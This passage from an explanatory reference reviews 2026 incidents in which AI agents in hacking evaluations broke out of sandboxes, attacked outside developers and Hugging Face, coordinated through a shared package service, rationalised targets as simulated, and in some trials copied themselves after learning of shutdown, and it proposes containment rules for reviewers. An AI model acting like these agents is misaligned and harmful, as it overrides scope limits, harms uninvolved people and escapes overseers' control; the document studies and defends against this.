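AISI's researchers found similar reasoning in the institute's own case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and identified the invalid arguments in its answers. In 90% of the answers, it treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that AISI had planted the project, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it used a rule that should have protected the maintainer as a reason to attack, arguing that a proper exercise would never allow an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

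All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers think training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence for this indirect.

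### Whether clear instructions would have helped

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested how the agent would have acted if it had known more. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary to limit its length. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added information to it, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of the agent's actions, so it couldn't reach anyone real.

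The researchers first added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

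This is fairly strong evidence that clearer instructions would have helped, but it also shows that they would not have been enough. At that rate, about five of 43 agents that reached the same point would still attack. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3% to 31%. A ban might also work better in the agent's original instructions than in a summary, where it conflicted with the plan the agent was already following.

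The gap between the model's answers and its actions is a problem for anyone assessing an agent by questioning it. Most of the other models in the experiment also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. For some of them, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so the size of the gap depends on the question.

Some news coverage blurred the difference between these simulations and the original incident. Constantin (2026) opens *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* by reporting that the model kept attacking real people's project even after being told they were real, but the experiments in which researchers told it this were simulated.

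Opus 4.7 seems to respond better to information about permission. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

In a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which named the permitted target. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other models in at most 8%.

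The newer Claude models did much better, at 1% or less, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that didn't look like tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

The rate of harmful behavior also depends heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in only 0.3% of AISI's runs. But in Anthropic's simulation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Neither test gives a good estimate of how often these models would attack strangers in ordinary use.

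### Tasks with no permitted solution

Blocked tasks contributed to the incidents at both organisations, as they did at OpenAI. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model looked online after they had trouble reaching their intended targets. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended route appear off limits, which Constantin said made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

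This is only part of the explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. But it is one of the easier causes to remove. Evaluators can check beforehand that a task has a permitted solution, and can give the agent a way to stop when it doesn't find one. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no way to abort its task.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

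AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and changes to test design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI had begun searching its past tests for similar behaviour and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

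Anthropic describes its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes, and asked outside evaluators to run theirs without internet access by default. It also asked them to state limits as instructions, such as telling an agent not to use the internet, rather than claiming that there is no internet. This is sensible because an instruction still applies if the agent finds an open connection and learns that the claim was false.

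Anthropic had already been improving its security since April. It had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had blocked outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters. But it admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The evaluations therefore lacked its strongest controls, even though Anthropic had deliberately switched off its models' usual safeguards for them.

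Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a monitor that read the agents' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks which systems an agent contacts doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of its actions.

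Other developers have had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August post by Meta about a hacking test that an outside party ran on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1. They also cite a September NBC News report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

Blocking internet access makes these tests less realistic. AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it, and a model that can't download tools or look up information may appear less dangerous than it is. Neither organisation has ruled out internet access. AISI now requires staff to justify it for each test, and Anthropic plans to work out with its evaluators whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its permitted scope. AISI (2026) has also adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

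## How the cases differ in reversibility, reach and harm to others

A reviewer could reasonably let Palisade repeat its experiment, but should refuse to let OpenAI repeat its July tests under the same conditions. In both, the agents broke into servers, ran their own programs there and went on to other machines. The cases differ mostly in who owned the servers and whether anyone could clean up afterwards.

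### Three measures

An agent's actions are reversible if people can find and undo all their effects. Even the agent's own developer can have trouble finding them. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on the research model's family, but the company later identified one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Good records help, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions. But some effects are permanent even when they are known. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it couldn't undo the copying of its private code, and the agents had put some private data on public pages.

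Reach is the number of machines, accounts and networks that an agent can affect, whether or not it does. It includes machines whose owners run code the agent publishes. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a package to one website, but 15 systems ran it.

Effects on third parties are the harms to people who never agreed to the activity, including the work of cleaning up after it. An agent can misbehave badly without causing any. For example, *Let It Flow* lists the harm from Alibaba's mining agent as lost training capacity, higher running costs, and legal and reputational risk, all of which fall on the developer.

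### The cases compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the published accounts. They apply to each setup as it was and don't cover what the same model could do in a different one.

| Case | How the agent got compute | Who permitted it | Copy of a model | Reversibility | Reach | Effects on third parties | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Sandbox with simulated services | AISI | In some tasks, inside the sandbox | Full | Narrow | None | End of each task |
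| Palisade | Break-ins on the researchers' own or rented machines | Palisade | Yes, though closed models copied Qwen | Full | Narrow | None | Researchers stopped the chain after three copies |
| Household devices | Television boxes and cloud machines from the researchers | Anthropic | Yes, of a smaller model | Full | Narrow | None | End of each trial |
| Cloudflare and Stripe | Accounts that the agent opens | The user and both companies | None reported | Partial | Medium | Depends on what the agent publishes | Still in operation |
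| Alibaba | Training processors, used for mining | Nobody permitted that use | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Firewall alerts led to an investigation |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Break-ins and exposed credentials | Nobody | None reported | Partial | Wide | Serious | Hugging Face shut out the agents, and OpenAI later blocked the test |
| Anthropic | Break-ins over an accidental internet connection | Nobody | None, according to Anthropic | Poor | Wide | Serious | End of each run |
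| AISI, July 2026 | Internet access meant for downloading tools | AISI permitted the access but not the attacks | None reported | Partial | Wide | Limited | AISI ended all runs after an alert |

"None reported" means only that the published accounts mention no copy. Anthropic explicitly stated that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic's case has the worst reversibility rating because the earliest of those incidents went unnoticed from April until late July.

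The narrow reach of Palisade's experiment depended partly on the agents following instructions. Air and colleagues named the target in each agent's instructions to keep the experiment to the chosen machines, but some agents downloaded weights from a public website, so they had at least some internet access. The household-device researchers had better protection. Saxton reports that they ran their test of spreading between devices behind a firewall.

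All three cases with wide reach affected outsiders, and none of the three with narrow reach did. This is partly true by definition, because an agent can't harm someone it can't reach. Wide reach also makes effects harder to undo, because investigators need each machine owner's cooperation. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it still hadn't managed to contact one of the three affected organisations. Reach is therefore the most useful of the three measures to limit in advance.

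### Compute as a means to another task

Agents usually sought compute as a means to some other task. Users of the Cloudflare and Stripe service want something like a website, and the server is incidental. OpenAI likewise describes the July incident as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

Anthropic's and AISI's agents fit the pattern less well because they were trying to complete a hacking challenge and had little use for extra processing power. RepliBench, Palisade and the household-device study give no evidence either way, because the researchers assigned the agents to obtain compute or install a model. Alibaba's agent is the clear exception, since mining cryptocurrency had no apparent use in its programming tasks.

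In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the agents appear to have sought access, such as a network route, a file or a stranger's approval for their code. As far as the published accounts show, no agent in the four incidents rented a machine. Alibaba's agent used processors it already had, and the others relied on exposed credentials, weak security or free accounts, so a cap on spending would probably have stopped none of them.

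### Copies made without a request

In the eight cases, agents are known to have copied a model only where people had asked them to. This includes the Palisade runs in which agents, most often ones running Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded weights from a public website without any hint. The researchers had told those agents to install a copy, so the agents chose only where to get the file.

There are exceptions outside the eight. In the Fudan trials, some agents copied themselves after learning of a plan to shut them down. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the agents had access to a group of machines and were under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tested tried to replicate.

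*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a related test in which an automated process repeatedly scales down running services to free up resources. In an earlier version, an agent could keep its service available by expanding it in place. The new version makes that harder, so copying itself to another machine becomes a plausible way to keep the service running.

An agent could therefore also copy itself as a means to complete another task. If an operator gives an agent control of many machines and tells it to keep a service online, the agent might copy itself without being asked to.

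### Permission and access to the weights

Researchers or users permitted the agents' access in RepliBench, the Palisade and household-device experiments, and the Cloudflare and Stripe service. Anthropic's agents had access by mistake, and OpenAI's agents took it without permission. Alibaba's and AISI's agents had access for one purpose and used it for another. These distinctions help a developer decide what to fix, but they make no difference to the people affected.

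Misuse of permitted access can be especially hard to detect. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a list of allowed addresses could have exposed the Alibaba agent's connection to an outside machine, but only if the agent had opened it through a tool that recorded the destination. The same kind of check would also miss mining the agent started outside such a tool.

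The cases also differ in whether the agent could have copied its own weights. Palisade's agents built on the open-weight Qwen models could have done so. Anthropic's models are closed, and Anthropic says it ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so an agent there would have needed another break-in to reach its weights. OpenAI's agents were probably closer to reaching their weights, since they gained administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure.

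The most dangerous combination is an agent that can take over other people's machines and also copy its own weights. None of the four incidents clearly involved both. Palisade's experiment did, but on machines that the researchers controlled. This is only slightly reassuring, because the public would be less likely to learn of such an incident if someone ran an open-weight agent privately. The organisations in the four incidents had searchable records and, in most cases, security staff watching for alerts, while a private individual may have neither.

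### Four grades of permission

The four grades below are this reference's proposal, not an established standard. They rank permissions by how much the operator can know about an agent's reach before the agent starts.

1. **Simulated services only.** The agent works in a sandbox with imitation companies, people and payments, and has no route out. The operator knows that it can't touch anything real. RepliBench belongs here.
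2. **A fixed set of rented machines.** A person chooses and pays for the machines, and the agent can't reach any others. The operator has a complete list. The household-device test behind a firewall fits this grade, and Palisade's experiment would fit if the network had blocked every other machine.
3. **Accounts and spending within a cap.** The agent can open accounts and choose machines, up to a total that a person has set. The operator knows the largest possible bill but not which machines the agent will use. The Cloudflare and Stripe service comes closest, although its default limit applies to each provider and not to the total.
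4. **Open-ended acquisition.** The agent finds its own money and machines, with no fixed limit on either. The operator can't know the machines or the cost in advance. Nobody granted this in any of the eight cases, but OpenAI's agents had taken something close to it by mid-July.

Simulated services are enough for a lot of useful research. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI found this entirely through simulations, so no outsiders were exposed to the attacks.

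The largest increase in risk among the first three grades comes when an agent can open its own accounts, because a spending cap only loosely limits how many machines it can run at once. Suppose a small server costs $5 a month, billed hourly at about 0.7 cents. A budget of $100 would pay for 20 servers for a month, or about 14,600 servers for one hour if the provider had no other limit. The agent could also act before anyone checked the bill. Neowin reports that going from installing the software to having a working website with Cloudflare and Stripe takes a few minutes.

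At this point, an agent could also rent a machine that no person had chosen and run a copy of itself there. Air and colleagues put the cost of the kind of processor that ran their 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, so $100 would keep one copy running for about two to four days. Using a closed model doesn't remove this risk, since Opus 4.6 installed an open-weight model in Palisade's tests.

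A grade describes what the operator means to permit, which may differ from what the agent can do. Anthropic intended its hacking tests to be closed simulations, but the machines had internet access. A reviewer who had approved those tests as "simulated services only" would have been wrong about the agents' reach. The reviewer has to check the environment itself. Each higher grade also needs stronger containment.

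### A permitted service that became a message board

OpenAI's package service, which let agents download software, is a borderline case that fits the grades poorly. The agents that left notes there in May opened no accounts, spent no money and didn't have to break into anything.

A reviewer might have treated the service as part of the sandbox and graded the setup as "simulated services only", although the service was real and had outbound access. The notes would not have changed that grade, but they greatly increased what each agent could do by letting it get files and advice from agents in other runs.

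*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a list of allowed destinations has the same weakness. The list would not have flagged the notes, because the service was already on it. The paper suggests letting agents read from the service but not write to it, which would require a record of each operation and its result. That restriction might have prevented the notes in May, although agents later found another way to pass messages through the same service.

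The grades could include separate permissions for reading, writing and running code on each service. That would handle this case better, but the grades would take much longer to apply, and the reviewer would still have to anticipate that agents might use a software library as a message board.

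## Containment a reviewer should require

A reviewer has to ask what would happen if an agent tried to exceed whatever permission is requested for it. There is no standard checklist. The nine conditions below draw on the incidents of 2026, the reforms that followed them and official advice. They are in the order a reviewer would raise them, because meeting an early condition well can make later ones easier to meet.

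The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The advice has no legal force, and much of it concerns attackers who trick or take over a company's agents. But the agencies also tell organisations to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and reviewers should assume the same of agents that run code on outside machines.

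### Simulated services where they are enough

The reviewer should first ask whether the requester needs real services. A simulation is usually enough to test whether an agent can open an account or install software on several machines, and it doesn't expose outsiders to the agent's mistakes. The requester should have to name something specific that a simulation couldn't show, such as how quickly a real cloud company closes a suspicious account, rather than cite a general wish for realism.

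A simulation protects outsiders only if it has no working connection to the real world. In Anthropic's tests, the company and its contractor both wrongly believed there was no such connection. Someone should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the agent starts and after every change to the setup.

### Weights out of the agent's reach

An agent should have no path to its own model's weights, even if it takes over every machine and credential it can reach. The requester should have to show more than that the agent has no login for the system storing the weights, because OpenAI's agents started without an administrator login for the company's research infrastructure and then obtained one.

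After the July incident, OpenAI had to search for copies of the research model's weights during an emergency. It removed those it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys, but it missed one version at first. A reviewer should ask for a list of all copies of the weights before the agent starts.

Nobody can meet this condition for an open-weight model, because the agent may be able to download the weights from a public website. The reviewer can still require the operator to block such downloads and use machines too small to run the model. These precautions also make sense for closed models, since Palisade's closed agents installed an open-weight model on the machines they entered.

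### Outbound access denied by default

An agent should be able to reach only the destinations on an approved list, and none of those destinations should be able to forward the agent's traffic elsewhere. The reviewer should treat every shared service as a way out, including one that only supplies software.

The July incident shows why containment should cover indirect routes to the internet as well as direct ones. According to OpenAI, on the night of 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then got out through the package service, which had its own outbound access.

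Under OpenAI's plan of August 2026, high-risk work may no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, although some of it can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI is putting one layer of network controls around each sandbox and another around the whole group of machines, so an agent would have to defeat both. OpenAI is also trying to prevent a machine that an agent has taken over from changing its own network rules.

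AISI made a less drastic change and still allows internet access when staff can justify it. This suits an organisation that sometimes needs realistic conditions, but it works only if someone is willing to reject weak justifications.

Shared services can also carry messages between agents, as OpenAI's package service did. Giving each agent its own copy removes the easiest way to pass these messages.

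### Accounts with a named owner

Every account an agent uses should belong to a named person who can close it at once. The provider should also enforce a fixed cap on total spending and on the total number of machines, because limits per provider or per payment can add up to much more than the owner intended.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a separate identity, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Having credentials expire when the job ends limits the damage from any that are forgotten. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts, because the agent could then keep using an approval that no longer applies.

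An agent shouldn't be able to give itself or another agent more access. This matters especially for accounts, because an agent that can create a second account may keep working after the owner closes the first. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### A written scope and a safe way to give up

The operator should write down which systems the agent may use, what it may do there and who can change those limits. The operator should also state in the same document that the agent may stop without finishing, because otherwise an agent that finds its task impossible has no acceptable way to end the run.

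Impossible or blocked tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), more of the company's training now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The two changes complement each other because evaluators can't always tell in advance whether a hard task has a solution.

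If agents are allowed to give up, some will abandon tasks they could have finished. An evaluator can record abandoned tasks separately from failures and let the agent try again, which takes much less work than cleaning up after an attack.

Approval to exceed an agent's limits should come from a person, through a channel that agents can't write to. During the July incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The security agencies similarly recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

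The network must block what an agent's instructions forbid, even when those instructions define the scope clearly. In AISI's later experiments, an explicit ban greatly reduced attacks on outsiders but didn't eliminate them.

### Monitoring by someone who can stop the run

Whoever monitors an agent needs the authority to stop it and a working switch to do so. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test but advised that the test could continue. AISI's staff stopped their runs quickly once alerted, but the alert came days late.

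Under OpenAI's August plan, the system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, the test continued because nobody had decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to continue it, which they couldn't have done because agents really were scanning the network. If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the test would have stopped almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

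The 30 minutes begin when the system pages staff, not when the agent acts. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If both steps take the full time, the agent can continue for an hour, plus the time the monitor took to detect the activity. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, which developed over days, but too slow for the malicious package in Anthropic's tests. It could also be too slow to prevent a copy like those Palisade's agents made.

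A reviewer should therefore require automatic blocking of actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing software or contacting strangers, and human monitoring of the rest. The agencies go further and recommend human checkpoints wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, including for outbound network traffic. AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block an action while a test is running. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

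OpenAI also now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and tests where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra models, OpenAI also requires this monitoring in any other work where the model can use tools. Such monitoring depends on agents writing openly about what they are doing.

Outsiders have found weaknesses in the monitors too. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week test at Anthropic, published in March, also found several. A reviewer should ask when someone last tried to defeat the monitor, and should treat an untested monitor as unproven.

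The agent also must not be able to edit the logs its monitors read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

Restarting tests needs as much care as stopping them. In July, agents got back onto the internet only a day after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. OpenAI's plan now assigns responsibility for approving a restart. The person who approves it should have to explain why the same thing won't happen again.

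### A list of everything the agent created

Stopping an agent doesn't remove the accounts, keys, programs and public messages it has left behind. At both OpenAI and AISI, later agents found such leftovers and used them. The operator should keep a list of everything the agent creates, and someone should check afterwards that each item is gone.

The agent can help compile the list of outside machines and services it has used, but the operator shouldn't rely on the agent alone. A cloud company's bill shows every paid machine, and network records show which outside services the agent contacted. Neither source is complete, because a free account never appears on a bill and a record of a connection may not show what the agent did there. Comparing both with the agent's list makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing item.

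Anything an agent creates is much harder to remove once it is on another organisation's system, as AISI found with GitHub. The agent should need a person's approval before creating anything the operator couldn't delete without outside help.

### Notice to affected outsiders

People whose systems an agent has entered need to know soon enough to protect themselves. They may have to change passwords, check what the agent took and warn their own customers. OpenAI took 29 days to notify Services Australia.

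OpenAI's August plan assigns responsibility for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline. A reviewer could reasonably require notice within a day of the operator identifying the system's owner, even if the investigation has barely begun. Some early notices would be wrong or incomplete, but the owner can usually do more with an early, uncertain warning than with a full account a month later.

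The operator should find a security contact for each approved destination before the run. The operator can't do this for systems that the agent reaches unexpectedly, so someone must also be assigned to find the owners of those systems and confirm that they received the message.

### Independent investigation

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least closely review these investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

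The investigators would establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active and how its reasoning changed over time. They would also try to find out whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with shorter ones to establish basic facts.

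The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this, since the investigators had no access to the main model and didn't cover the causes in training. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. They acknowledge that while negotiating edits, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's goodwill for their next investigation are not fully independent.

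The operator should agree to the terms of any investigation before the run, when nobody knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. The terms should cover who investigates, which records the operator will keep and who decides what to publish. For a small deployment, the investigator could be a security team from another part of the organisation.

Giving outside investigators access also creates risks, because they handle sensitive material. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This is a reason to choose investigators with good security and to let them work on the company's premises when necessary.

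*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* draws a comparison with aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where organisations routinely investigate accidents and formally report them, along with near-misses. Studying near-misses would be valuable for AI agents too. OpenAI had several in May and June, and a careful investigation of any of them might have prevented the attack in July.

### What biosafety review offers

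Biology laboratories have long used four biosafety levels to match precautions to danger. The lowest is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and the highest is for dangerous organisms for which there is often no vaccine or treatment. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

Institutional biosafety committees review the work itself. Under long-standing guidelines, the US National Institutes of Health requires institutions that receive its funding for certain genetic research to have such a committee, with at least two members who have no other connection to the institution. The committee must approve riskier experiments before they begin. Researchers can start some less risky work as soon as they notify the committee, and some routine work needs no review.

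Two parts of this system would work well for agents. Containment can get stricter as the permission gets broader, and the reviewer can decide before the work begins, when little would be lost by refusing. Including outsiders on the committee is also a good idea, since colleagues may find it hard to refuse a project their employer wants.

An AI agent can spread faster than a laboratory infection. Someone who catches an infection in a laboratory may take days to pass it on, which gives health officials time to trace contacts. In Palisade's experiment, a model copied itself through machines in three more countries in less than three hours. A committee that meets once a month can approve the arrangements for stopping an agent, but it meets too rarely to stop one itself.

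Unlike microbes, OpenAI's agents also looked for gaps in the laboratory's procedures and told one another what they found. A cabinet that contained a virus last year will probably still contain it, but a new model may escape a sandbox that held its predecessor. Approval for an agent should therefore lapse when the model changes or its harness improves substantially.

### Whether anyone has to approve

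None of the European, American or Chinese rules on advanced AI discussed above requires a public body to approve an agent's access to outside machines in advance. A cloud company can refuse a customer, but it usually has no reason to examine what the customer's agent is for.

Some organisations review their own work. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leaders, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Both helped review the response to the July incident. OpenAI's report doesn't describe either as having to approve individual tests beforehand. AISI's requirement to justify internet access comes closer to prior approval, but it applies only to AISI's own tests.

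Reviewing an agent before it gets access to outside machines is therefore voluntary. A company could start now by giving one person the authority to refuse access and letting that person consult someone outside the company.

### A request for four machines

Suppose a university library wants an agent to turn old newspaper scans into searchable text. The library asks for permission to let the agent rent four machines for about 60 hours at $2.50 an hour each, which would cost about $600.

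The library's budget officer wants to know how much money a fault could waste, for example if the agent gets stuck while the machines keep running. The most that an unnoticed fault could cost is:

machines × hourly price × hours between checks

The maximum loss is 4 × $2.50 × 24 = $240 with one check a day, and $10 with a check every hour. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the average loss is half the maximum. This example also assumes that each check costs $5 in librarian time.

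| Checks | Largest loss from one fault | Average loss from one fault | Staff cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | $240 | $120 | $5 |
| Every hour | $10 | $5 | $120 |

Hourly checks save $115 per fault on average but cost an extra $115 a day, so they would pay for themselves only if the agent had a fault every day. On these figures alone, the library should check once a day or have a program do the checking.

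However, the calculation assumes that the agent can't rent a fifth machine and that every check finds the fault. If the account allowed 400 machines, a fault could cost $1,000 an hour. With four machines, if each check had only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the average loss would triple, to $360 with daily checks and $15 with hourly ones, unless a spending cap stopped the machines first.

The rent is also unrelated to the harm the agent could do to other people. Breaking into a stranger's server from one of these machines might cost the library a few cents, but investigating the break-in afterwards could be extremely expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI model access to study the Hugging Face attack, nearly 1,700 times the $240 in the budget officer's calculation. The library's incident would presumably be much smaller, but even a few days of a security specialist's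 time would cost more than the whole project.

Finally, the calculation ignores copying. Judging by the prices in Palisade's paper, a $2.50-an-hour machine could have a processor good enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model from the paper's four-country experiment. Installing that model might take less than an hour, so the hourly check could come too late. The reviewer should ask whether slower, cheaper machines would be enough.

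If the library does need fast processors, the reviewer should approve a narrower version of the request, in which a librarian rents the four machines and the agent runs the job on them. The library gets the same result, and the agent doesn't need to open accounts or buy anything.

| Condition | What the library has to do |
|---|---|
| Simulated services | Try the agent on 100 pages in a sandbox before renting anything |
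| Weights | Leave the agent's model with its developer, and block downloads of other models |
| Outbound access | Let the machines reach only one store, which holds the scans and the approved text-recognition software |
| Account | Have a named librarian open it, with limits of four machines and $600 and a login that expires after three days |
| Scope | List the permitted scans, and tell the agent to skip and report pages that it can't read |
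| Monitoring | Run an automatic check every five minutes that shuts down the machines after any attempt to reach another address, and let only the librarian restart them |
| Removal | Compare the provider's records with the agent's list, then delete the machines and the login |
| Notice | Tell the owner of any affected outside system within a day |
| Investigation | Keep the logs where the agent can't edit them, and have the university's security office investigate any serious fault |

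With checks every five minutes, an unnoticed fault could waste at most about 83 cents. More importantly, a misbehaving agent could escape only by finding a weakness in the store or the network controls. The store is the most likely weak point because it is a shared service. The agent should be able to write its results only to a folder that no other agent can read.

The library should have to submit a new request if it later wants the agent to choose its own provider, because the reviewer would no longer know in advance which machines the agent could reach. Several of these conditions would also be much harder to check.

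### Whether routine agents would swamp reviewers

A company that uses agents to write software may start thousands of them a day. If it started 5,000 and a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 417 hours a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Most reviewers would probably begin to approve everything, which would be worse than fewer, more careful reviews.

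A reviewer can avoid this by approving a type of setup once. The company could describe a standard sandbox with a short list of permitted destinations, and any agent that stayed within it could start without further review. If 99% of the agents fitted that description, reviewing the other 50 would take about four hours a day. To sort them, a reviewer could follow the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures.

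The same approach can make human review of outbound traffic practical. A person who had to approve every connection would soon stop reading the requests, but could approve a list of destinations and review only attempts to reach others.

Standing approvals can go out of date. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Each standing approval should therefore have an expiry date and should end sooner if the company adopts a more capable model.

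### Whether contained tests understate ability

AISI had allowed internet access because an agent tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. If a developer then released the model because of a low score, containment during the test would have made the public less safe.

Evaluators can reproduce useful parts of the internet inside the test environment with stored web pages, approved tools and simulated companies. They can add more if agents keep failing for lack of something an attacker would have. This takes work and will never reproduce everything, so a developer should treat the capability they measure as a minimum and leave a margin when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

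Containment reduces the accuracy of a test less than it first appears, because open access can also make the results inaccurate. An agent that finds a published solution online may get a high score without having the skill being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways to cheat, which revealed a lot about their behaviour but little about how many of the assigned tasks they could solve.

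For the few questions that can only be tested on the real internet, the reviewer could allow access to particular sites after the agent has completed a contained version of the test. A person should watch all of that run, and the agent should be unable to publish anything or contact strangers.

### Users of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home without permission, and a criminal wouldn't ask for it. Prior review can't solve this problem, which is likely to grow as open-weight models become as capable as the models that attacked Hugging Face.

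Review is still worthwhile where it is possible. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Alibaba each controlled the setup in which their agents misbehaved, and could have had someone review it first. The strongest models also tend to appear inside companies months before anyone publishes weights of similar quality. Careful tests during that time can show defenders what to prepare for, provided the tests don't cause the harm themselves.

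The last chance to review an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights. The reviewer should assume that some users will remove the safeguards, build better harnesses and give the model unrestricted internet access. The developer won't be able to enforce conditions on accounts, monitoring or shutdown after release, so the reviewer shouldn't rely on them. The decision should depend on what the model could do without containment and whether the people it might affect could defend themselves.

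Those people can't rely on a reviewer they have never met. After its own incident, AISI gave organisations mostly ordinary security advice: keep basic protections in place and be careful about accepting code from strangers.
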